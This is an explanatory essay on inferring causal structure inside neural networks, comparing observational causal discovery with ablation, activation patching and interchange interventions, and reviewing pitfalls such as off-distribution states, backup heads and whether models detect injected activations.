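# Inferring Causal Structure in Neural Networks from Observation Rather than Intervention

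## The question and the background it needs

Causal discovery is the part of statistics that infers causes and effects from data. To apply it to a neural network, a researcher runs a trained network on many ordinary inputs, records many of its internal values without altering them, and works out from their correlations which values cause which others. Most research on the causes of network behaviour instead relies on intervention, in which researchers change something inside the network, or in its input, and watch what follows. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of that research, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note that this is what "causal method" generally means in the field.

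In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave a language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". They identified variables inside the model, which they call features. One is a feature for the word "Digital". Another, labelled "say _D", makes the model more likely to write a D in the right place, and a third, labelled "say DAG", does the same for the whole string. On this text, "say _D" and "say DAG" are active together. "Say _D" may drive "say DAG", or the word "Digital" may switch both on, so that they rise and fall together without either affecting the other.

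One way to find out is to keep the text the same, force "say _D" to zero in the middle of the computation, and check whether "say DAG" drops. Another is to record, without changing anything, the values of "say _D", "say DAG", the "Digital" feature and as many other variables as possible over thousands of texts. If "Digital" switches both on and nothing else connects them, then among texts with the same value of "Digital", the value of "say _D" should not help predict "say DAG". If it does help, one of the two plausibly influences the other.

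Ameisen and colleagues concluded that the letter features feed "say DAG". They computed the arrows in their graphs from the weights of a more readable stand-in for the model and the internal values on that one text. They then perturbed features to check arrows of this kind, and the results mostly agreed with the graphs.

### Layers, activations, features and circuits

A neural network computes in layers. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the input is $a^{(0)} = x$, each layer applies a function to the output of the layer before it,

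$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}), \quad l = 1, \dots, L,$$

and the last layer gives the output $y = a^{(L)}$. Each $a^{(l)}$ is a long list of numbers. A single number in the list, the value that one unit of the network takes on a given input, is an activation. Chance plays no part in these equations: run the same text twice and every activation comes out the same. When activations vary across a recording, they vary because the texts do.

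Individual units make awkward variables because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units and spreads each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network designed to get around this. It learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at once. Each number measures how strongly one SAE feature is active, where a feature is a direction in the space of activations. Many SAE features match something a person can name.

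The features in the acronym case come from a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of certain blocks of the model from their inputs. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at any one position in a text.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a network's components that accounts for one behaviour. In the acronym case it runs from the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the matching letter features, and from those to "say DAG" and the output.

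### Observing a value and setting it

Two variables correlate, in the loose sense used here, when knowing the value of one changes the probabilities for the other: $P(Y \mid X = x) \neq P(Y)$. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If the activations at some layer predict very well whether a chatbot will refuse a request, that layer does not necessarily cause the refusal. Earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both, and the recorded values would look the same. Such a common cause is called a confounder.

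We need a causal graph to state the difference exactly. This is a diagram without cycles where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines X as a direct cause of Y if changing X alone changes Y under some setting of all the other variables. A cause is direct only relative to the variables drawn, so an arrow from "say _D" to "say DAG" may stand for thousands of intermediate activations that the diagram leaves out.

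A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Write Z for the "Digital" feature, X for "say _D" and Y for "say DAG". If Z drives both of the others and they do not affect each other, the equations are

$$Z := N_Z, \quad X := f_X(Z, N_X), \quad Y := f_Y(Z, N_Y).$$

The noise terms represent whatever the diagram omits. A network has no randomness of its own, so its noise terms represent everything else about the text. An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged.

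As an invented example, suppose each variable is either on (1) or off (0), and Z is on in half of all texts. In the common-cause model, X and Y are each on in 90% of the texts where Z is on and in 10% of those where Z is off, and they are independent of each other once Z is fixed. In a rival model, the chain, Z affects X as before, but Y depends only on X. Y is on in 82% of the texts where X is on and in 18% of those where X is off.

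| Probability that Y is on | Common cause: X ← Z → Y | Chain: Z → X → Y |
|---|---|---|
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=0)$ | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=0))$ | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=1, Z=1)$ | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| $P(Y=1 \mid X=0, Z=1)$ | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Both models give the same joint probabilities for X and Y, so recording only those two variables cannot distinguish the models, however much data is collected. An intervention that forces X on does distinguish them, because it leaves the probability that Y is on at 50% in the common-cause model but raises it to 82% in the chain.

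It is worth seeing where the gap between 0.82 and 0.50 comes from. Under the common cause, 90% of the texts with X on also have Z on, so the probability that Y is on is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Forcing X on does nothing to the texts. Z is still on in only half of them, and the sum becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. In general, when Z is the only confounder (and X does not itself affect Z),

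$$P(Y \mid X = x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z \mid X = x),$$

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z).$$

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the values of Z. We can estimate every term on the right of the lower formula from observational data (values recorded while the system runs undisturbed). So given the right graph, we can estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out.

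Recording Z also helps with the hard part, which is finding the right graph. In the common-cause model, Y is on in 90% of the texts with Z on, whether X is on or off. X and Y are then conditionally independent given Z, meaning that X does not help predict Y once Z is known. In the chain, X still makes a large difference to how often Y is on. A researcher who had recorded all three variables could therefore reject one of the two models without intervening on the network. But an association that remains after conditioning on Z does not, by itself, rule out another, unrecorded common cause.

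### Why the weights do not settle it

An obvious objection is that there is no need to infer a network's causal structure, because anyone who has its weights, the learned numbers that fix every function $f^{(l)}$, already has its complete causal model. Geiger and colleagues grant that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about such a system. They add that researchers can measure and manipulate its smallest parts with perfect precision, which nobody can do with an economy or the weather.

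They answer that the complete model is unreadable because it accounts for the output in terms of vectors and weight matrices, which give a person no grasp of the principles at work. Mueller and colleagues likewise argue that the full computation graph is too large to serve as the explanation. The wiring rules out some effects, since a later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single pass, but a densely connected network still has a huge number of possible connections. People want to know which few of them matter on real inputs, among variables they can understand.

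There is decent evidence that a minority of connections accounts for most of a model's behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph for even a short text can have millions of arrows, and that they could typically cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing only 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graphs still often hold hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched a variety of language models for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates the full output. A small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the model's most probable next words).

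*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic research note, suggests that large weights are an unreliable guide to which connections are important. It describes a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, rewritten as about 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the direct effect of one readable component on another. For the input token "IN" (a token is a word or piece of a word), the largest virtual weight to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The weight is large because many components have to share a narrow channel inside the model, which leaves some of them connected for no useful reason.

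To find the weights that matter, the researchers had to run text through the model. They estimated how much each weight moves the output, averaged over roughly 537 million tokens. By that measure, the "utions" weight was around a thousand times less effective than the strongest weights from the same token. Deleting the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. The remaining 15% are still about 50 million weights, so the result is much better evidence that most connections hardly matter than that only a handful do. It still answers the objection, because which connections matter depends on the inputs as well as the weights, and one learns about the inputs by recording what happens on them. The same note reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial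 model, many virtual weights connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

Researchers can intervene on real inputs as well, so none of this yet favours observation over intervention. The case for observation rests on two objections to intervention. First, Joshi and colleagues point out that perturbing neurons and measuring the results takes many experiments. Second, activation patching, the standard technique of replacing an activation with one recorded on another input, can put the network into states that no ordinary input produces. If recordings alone could reveal the causal graph, researchers could avoid the second problem.

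The strong claim is that correlations are enough if one observes enough variables. This idea has a mathematical basis. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, an introductory essay, illustrates it with an invented survey of weight, exercise and internet use, in which 10% of people who exercise are overweight, against 28% of those who do not. From all three variables together, the essay concludes that being overweight makes people exercise less and that exercise has no effect on weight, even though the two percentages alone seem to show a benefit. If that is right, making everybody exercise would leave 21% of the population overweight, the same as before. According to the essay, people thought this kind of inference was fundamentally impossible until Judea Pearl, Peter Spirtes, Thomas Verma and others systematized it in the 1980s.

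The strong form still goes too far, as the essay's own counterexample shows. Some different graphs over the same three variables predict exactly the same pattern of dependence and independence, so data on those variables cannot distinguish them. That leaves the weak form: given stated assumptions, observation narrows the possibilities to a Markov equivalence class, the set of all causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The two main assumptions are causal sufficiency (every common cause of the measured variables is itself measured) and faithfulness (every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel).

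Joshi and colleagues hold that interventional evidence can tell a cause from a confounder and that associational evidence cannot. This is correct for two correlated variables with nothing else assumed. The weak form adds further variables and explicit assumptions. Joshi and colleagues also ask for the data or assumptions that a causal claim needs, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the assumptions are true of trained networks.

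Few experiments address this directly. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses under an ambiguous rule. They could predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar inputs just by observing their attention patterns (how strongly each position in the string draws on the others). They take this as a challenge to the view that only intervention can explain behaviour. The result shows that observation is informative, but predicting what a model will do is easier than recovering the graph of causes inside it. *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, a methods page on applying causal discovery to transformer circuits, warns that sufficiency and faithfulness may not hold perfectly in neural networks, and recommends treating any graph found this way as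 a candidate circuit to be validated by intervention.

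## What direct intervention does, and how it can mislead

Researchers normally validate a candidate circuit by intervening on it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that even researchers who find their variables by correlation, for instance with SAEs, often use an intervention as the final test of whether those variables are meaningful. Interventions deserve much of this trust, but they can miss real causes and confirm false ones.

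### Ablation, activation patching and interchange intervention

Ablation removes the contribution of one component, such as a unit or an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text). A researcher first runs the network on an input and records how strongly it favours the correct answer. She then runs the same input again, replacing the component's activation with a constant and letting the later layers compute as usual, and measures how much less strongly the network favours the correct answer.

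Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a sample of general text. Mueller (2024) writes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers generally consider zero unprincipled unless it is the unit's default value, as it is for SAE features. The mean can be just as artificial. Mueller borrows an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which two units' activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a pair of values the units never take.

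Activation patching uses a value that the component really took on another input. Mueller's example is subject-verb agreement:

1. Run the network on "The managers" and record the activation $a'$ of the chosen component.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record a metric $m$, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" (a logit is the raw score that the network gives a possible next token).
3. Run "The manager" again with $a'$ in place of the component's own activation, and record $m$ once more.

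The change in the metric is the component's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = m(x;\, do(a = a')) - m(x).$$

The two inputs differ as little as possible, so that the patch changes little besides the grammatical number. If $m$ rises a lot, the component probably carries information about whether the subject is plural. To find a whole circuit, researchers repeat this for many components and the connections between them.

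An interchange intervention is the same kind of swap, used to test a hypothesis about what the swapped part represents. For agreement, the hypothesis might be that the network first works out whether the subject is plural and then picks the verb from that alone. The variable "plural" need not sit in any one unit. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, therefore looks for an invertible matrix $W$ that re-expresses a layer's activations $h$ so that a few coordinates hold the variable. The swap takes those coordinates from a source input and everything else from a target input:

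$$\hat h = W^{-1}\big((I - D)\,W h^{\text{target}} + D\,W h^{\text{source}}\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that picks out the coordinates for "plural". The network carries on from $\hat h$, and the researcher checks whether it gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. The share of swaps for which it does is the interchange intervention accuracy. DAS trains $W$ to get these answers right while the network's own weights stay fixed.

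### The case for intervening

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers control a network far more completely than anyone controls a brain or an economy. Researchers can run the same text with and without a change to a single activation and compare the results. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so trials compare groups. Mueller notes that many alternatives to counterfactual theories of causation are appealing because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in settings such as clinical trials. They are easy to obtain in a network, and he concludes that counterfactual theories are still the most useful for interpretability, provided that researchers interpret the results correctly.

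The biggest advantage of intervention is that it also handles unrecorded confounders. If forcing "say _D" to zero makes "say DAG" drop, the change in "say _D" caused the drop, whatever causes the two share. The researcher can conclude this without assuming causal sufficiency or faithfulness.

However, this conclusion applies to the network in the state that the intervention created. To say how the network works on ordinary text, we also have to assume that this state is similar enough to those ordinary text produces, which setting a value exactly doesn't guarantee.

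### States the network never reaches

Grant and colleagues examined this assumption, starting with a geometric argument. Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One input gives $c + (r, 0)$ and another gives $c + (0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives $c + (r, r)$, which lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. No input in the class produces this pair of values, although each value occurs separately.

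The general theorem is that coordinate patches always stay within the natural set only if every value of each unit can occur with every combination of values of the others. A convex natural set meets this condition only if it is a box aligned with the axes. One response to the off-distribution problem is to patch only with natural values. This rules out extreme settings, such as those in experiments Grant and colleagues mention that multiply a feature's activation by up to 15, but it doesn't rule out unnatural combinations of values.

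To see how much this happens in practice, they tested three methods on language models from the Llama family:

- Mean-difference patching adds a fixed vector to the activations, namely the average activations under one condition minus the average under another.
- SAE reconstruction replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them.
- Boundless DAS is a version of the interchange method described above.

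They compared natural and altered activations by the earth mover's distance. Picture each set of activation vectors as a pile of earth spread over many points. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - \hat h_j \rVert,$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the earth that moves from natural state $h_i$ to altered state $\hat h_j$. For all three methods the distance was larger than the baseline, a comparison of natural activations with other natural activations. Grant and colleagues add that this alone doesn't make the methods invalid or their claims wrong.

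Some divergence is harmless. If the state is $h + v$, where $v$ is the unnatural part, and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix $M$ with $Mv = 0$, then $M(h + v) = Mh$ and the layer's output is unchanged. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of some coordinate, an unusual magnitude makes no difference. But whether the divergence is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. Even when $v$ leaves the output unchanged, it can change the individual products that are summed to produce it, so a claim about one particular weight could be wrong.

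Divergence is pernicious, in their terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural states but affects the output after the intervention. They constructed a small example. Four activations $h_1, \dots, h_4$ feed three units, each of which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)$$

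$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network outputs "class A" if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is above zero and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The researcher subtracts the mean of the B states from the mean of the A states, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adds this vector to each B state to see whether the output changes to "class A".

| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
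|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both answers change to A, which could be mistaken for confirmation that the vector carries whatever the network uses to recognise class A. That reading is plausible for the second B state, because the change runs through $u_1$, which natural A states also use. For the first B state, the change runs entirely through $u_3$, which is zero on all four natural states and so plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

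Researchers may also miss the problem if they test only some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class and an extra input that represents context. After the patch, the first B state gives the expected answer as long as the context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75 it gives the third class, although without the patch no context value below 1 could produce that answer.

One suggested safeguard is to move the patched state to the nearest point among or between the natural A states. In the example, that point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ for both patched states. There $u_3$ is inactive and the answer returns to B, which exposes the false confirmation. But although the point lies midway between two natural A states, it is not a natural state itself, and the sum there is exactly zero. The safeguard therefore also cancels the change that ran through $u_1$.

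Their main remedy is an extra penalty during the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural states in which every variable already has the values that the swap should produce. Calling this average $h_{CL}$, they penalise altered states that are far from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, training with only a modified version of the penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The resulting alignment also worked better on classes it had not been trained on. These results are encouraging, but the penalty requires a hypothesis about the variables and examples of every combination of their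 values, so it does not help with a simple ablation. Grant and colleagues also say that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not guarantee that there are none.

The measurements on language models show that off-distribution states are common, but the example of a hidden pathway comes from a network built by hand to contain one. Grant and colleagues don't show that any published circuit is wrong for this reason. They say that any divergence that can affect later layers might be pernicious, and that they have no general way to tell when it is.

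### Causes that a single ablation misses

Interventions can also mislead when the altered state is ordinary. Some language models have backup heads, which take over a job when the attention head that normally does it is ablated. Researchers call a related form of self-repair the Hydra effect. Mueller classifies both as preemption, a term from philosophy. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

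Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer, and a backup head that normally adds nothing starts to add 2 when the first head is removed. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 1. This correctly measures the effect of removing the head but understates the 3 it contributes on ordinary text.

Mueller expects a search by ablation to find the main component and miss the backup. This holds if the backup compensates only partly, as in the example. If it compensated fully, ablating the main head alone would change nothing, and the search would miss both. The standard fix is to keep the components already found ablated and search again for others that now have an effect.

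Overdetermination is harder to deal with. Here both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and either would have been enough. Suppose two units $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both on, with value 1, and a later unit computes

$$B = \min(1,\; A_1 + A_2).$$

Ablating either unit alone leaves $B$ at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. In Mueller's example, one unit detects geography terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a unit that predicts country names. On a narrow set of texts, the two detectors might always be active together, and then ablating only one would show no effect.

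Ablating the two units together reveals them, if the researcher knows which two to pick. Mueller also recommends the reverse test, which switches a component on for inputs where it is normally off. In the example, activating either unit on a text where both are off raises $B$ from 0 to 1. More varied texts also help, because they include cases where only one of the two is active.

It is unclear how much overdetermination matters in practice. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous kind in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. But networks clearly contain a lot of redundancy, since people can prune them without much loss of performance. Backup heads are a better-documented problem than simultaneous overdetermination.

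A third way to miss causes is to keep only the components that change the final output. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. In general, A can cause B and B can cause C even if C would have happened without A, so a test that looks only at C can miss A.

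Mueller found a case of this in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists, such as predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3, contained a succession feature in layer 3 with no arrows leading into it. He reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found features for specific numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The model used these features to compute the next number, but the original search had left them out. Keeping every such local effect would make the graph unreadable, so researchers have to compromise.

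### The number of experiments

Testing one component on one input takes one additional run of the network. If $n$ components have a fixed order and each can affect only later ones, there are up to $n(n-1)/2$ candidate edges. With 1,000 components, there are 1,000 single-component ablations, up to 499,500 candidate edges, and $2^{1000}$ possible sets of components to ablate jointly. Each experiment also needs repeating over many inputs. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* had tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

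Mueller concludes that nobody can test all combinations of components, and suggests greedy search as a compromise. A greedy search builds a set by adding, at each step, the component with the largest effect. This takes much less computation, but it can fail on the cases that motivate joint ablation, because ablating one unit of an overdetermined pair has no effect unless the other is also ablated.

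The other common reply to the cost is to approximate patching with gradients, a method called attribution patching. Instead of replacing each activation $a$ with $a'$ and rerunning the network, the researcher calculates how steeply the metric responds to $a$ and extrapolates in a straight line:

$$\text{IE} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

A single backward pass gives the slope for every activation, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass can replace thousands of patches for a given pair of inputs. The estimate is good when the metric responds almost linearly between $a$ and $a'$, but bad when the response levels off. In the example with $B = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, the slope with both units on is zero, so the method assigns each unit no effect. Adding the two estimates to approximate a joint ablation also gives zero, although ablating both units would take $B$ from 1 to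 0. Gradients make it practical to screen many edges, but they don't reveal redundant causes, and any edge that matters still needs to be checked with a real patch.

### Whether models detect altered activations

People may behave differently when they realise an experimenter is manipulating them. If a language model can detect changes to its activations, an intervention might have effects besides the intended one. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 looked for this ability.

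Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told models made by Anthropic that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they detected one. On some trials he added a concept vector to the activations. The vector for a word was the model's activations on a request to talk about that word, minus the average over other words. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones produced garbled text. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

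Others have since run similar tests on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) also tried removing the direction in activation space that makes a model refuse requests, on the theory that training to refuse teaches models to deny having thoughts. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven models to detect injections.

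| Experiment | Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% (detected and named) | 0 in 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 0 in 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on layer | 0 in 50 trials |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8%; 63.8% without the refusal direction | 0%; 7.3% |
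| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters | 0.3%; 39.9% with the document | Up by 0.6% |
| Rivera and Africa | Seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters | 0–8.1%; 43.3–95.5% after training | 0% after training |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because Lederman and Mahowald counted only coherent replies and the experiments used injections of different strengths. Still, the results show fairly consistently that models miss most injections without special training or prompting, and that false alarms are rare in models trained as assistants. Macar and colleagues found no ability to detect injections in base models, which haven't had that assistant training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

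It is much less clear what the models are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald found that an injection can make a model more inclined to say yes to questions of this kind. In one setting, Qwen agreed on 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands. At many layers, it also said that another model had received an injection as often as it said so about itself. At the layers where this bias was smaller, the detection rate stayed above the rates for all these controls. But the models often couldn't identify the concept, and 74.8% of Qwen's specific wrong guesses were "apple".

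In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but didn't change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both seemed able to detect real injections, but they often classified these trials as injections too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a separate answer. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may simply be sensitive to anything irregular.

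Whether this counts as introspection hardly matters for judging interventions, because a general reaction to irregularity would also be an unwanted side effect. A more important limitation is that these experiments add strong vectors and then question the model directly, whereas a typical patch replaces one component's activation with a natural value without questioning the model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

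The most relevant evidence may be about the model's internals rather than its answers. Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injected vectors to features that respond to vectors in many different directions and suppress other features that promote the default answer, "no". If they are right, injecting a vector for "bread" changes the model's processing of bread and also activates features that respond to the disturbance. A researcher who measured only the final output could mistake the influence of these features for an effect of the concept.

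## How a third variable can reveal causal direction

Recording activations avoids the side effects of interventions, but a correlation between two variables doesn't show which one, if either, causes the other. If "say _D" correlates with "say DAG", then "say DAG" correlates equally with "say _D". With three or more variables, the pattern of correlations can sometimes reveal the direction of causation.

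### Why two variables are not enough

Suppose X and Y each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If X causes Y through a linear equation with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the model is

$$X := N_X, \quad Y := 0.6X + N_Y, \quad \mathrm{Var}(N_Y) = 0.64.$$

If Y causes X instead, the model is

$$Y := M_Y, \quad X := 0.6Y + M_X, \quad \mathrm{Var}(M_X) = 0.64.$$

Both models produce Gaussian data with the same means, variances and correlation, and those numbers completely determine a Gaussian distribution over two variables. A million samples from one model would look just like a million samples from the other. The same construction works for any correlation ρ, with a slope of ρ and a noise variance of $1 - \rho^2$. A hidden common cause would fit equally well. (Noise that isn't Gaussian can leave traces of the direction in the finer shape of the data, which some algorithms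 use, but the correlation itself never contains them.)

For variables that are either on or off, we can see the problem by counting. A probability table for two such variables has four entries that must sum to 1, so three are free. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* gives an example where earthquakes happen in 10% of years and recessions in 20%. If the two are unrelated, both should happen in 2% of years. A graph with no arrow has only two free numbers, so data can refute it, for example by showing both events in 8% of years.

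A graph with one arrow between two yes-or-no variables has three free numbers, whichever way the arrow points. They are the probability of the cause and the probabilities of the effect with and without the cause. These are enough to match any table of how often the two variables occur together. For example, suppose 80% of earthquake years have a recession and 40% of recession years have an earthquake. The same records could arise whether earthquakes cause recessions or recessions cause earthquakes.

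### Chains, forks and colliders

Now add a third variable, C, with an arrow between A and C and another between C and B, but none between A and B. There are three patterns:

- In a chain, A → C → B or A ← C ← B, the influence of one end reaches the other through C.
- In a fork, A ← C → B, C is a common cause.
- In a collider, A → C ← B, C is a common effect.

In a chain or a fork, A and B normally correlate but are independent given C. In a collider, A and B are independent but become dependent given C.

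Learning that a common effect has occurred can connect two unrelated causes. The same essay illustrates this with a burglar alarm that minor earthquakes can also set off. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglar is 63%. If we then hear that there was an earthquake, the probability falls to 2%, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Burglars and earthquakes are still unrelated overall, and are related only among the occasions when the alarm sounds.

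The same thing happens with continuous variables. Let A and B be independent with variance 1, and let

$$C := A + B + N, \quad \mathrm{Var}(N) = 1.$$

C has variance 3, so its correlation with A is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$, and likewise with B. The correlation between A and B is 0. To see what happens when we know C, we need the partial correlation, which measures the linear relationship that remains between A and B after we account for C:

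$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\, r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0 - 1/3}{2/3} = -0.5.$$

For example, if we learn that C is 3, our best guess is that A, B and the noise are 1 each. If we then learn that A is 2, B and the noise must add up to 1, so our best guess for B drops to 0.5.

By contrast, in a linear chain A → C → B with the same two correlations of 0.577, the correlation between A and B is the product of the two, $0.577 \times 0.577 = 1/3$. The numerator of the partial correlation is then $1/3 - 1/3 = 0$.

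| Graph | A and C | C and B | A and B | A and B given C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → C → B | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Chain: A ← C ← B | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Fork: A ← C → B | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Collider: A → C ← B | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | −0.5 |

A researcher who measured only A and C would find a correlation of 0.577 in every case and couldn't tell which causes the other. Measuring B as well can settle the direction. If B correlates with C but not with A, then C does not cause A, because otherwise B's influence would have reached A through C. Given causal sufficiency, the remaining explanation is that A causes C. Without that assumption, a hidden common cause of A and C would also fit the data.

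### Reading independences off larger graphs

In larger graphs, two variables may be connected along several routes at once. The rule for working out which independences a graph implies is called d-separation. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way each arrow points. Knowing the values of a set of variables S blocks a path if at least one of these holds:

- the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S
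- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any variable downstream of it is in S

If S blocks every path between X and Y, then S d-separates them. X and Y are then independent given S in every structural causal model with that graph and mutually independent noise terms, whatever its equations.

*Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* gives the example of a pavement. The season affects whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Either one makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Two paths connect the sprinkler and the rain, one through the season and one through the wet pavement.

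| What we know | Sprinkler ← Season → Rain | Sprinkler → Wet ← Rain | Sprinkler and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Open | Blocked | Dependent |
| Season | Blocked | Blocked | Independent |
| Season and wet | Blocked | Open | Dependent |
| Season and slippery | Blocked | Open | Dependent |

The last row shows why the rule mentions downstream variables. A slippery pavement is probably wet, so learning that it is slippery has the same effect as learning that it is wet, but weaker. In the numerical example, suppose we observe D instead of C, where D is C plus further noise of variance 1. The partial correlation of A and B given D is −1/3, compared with −0.5 given C.

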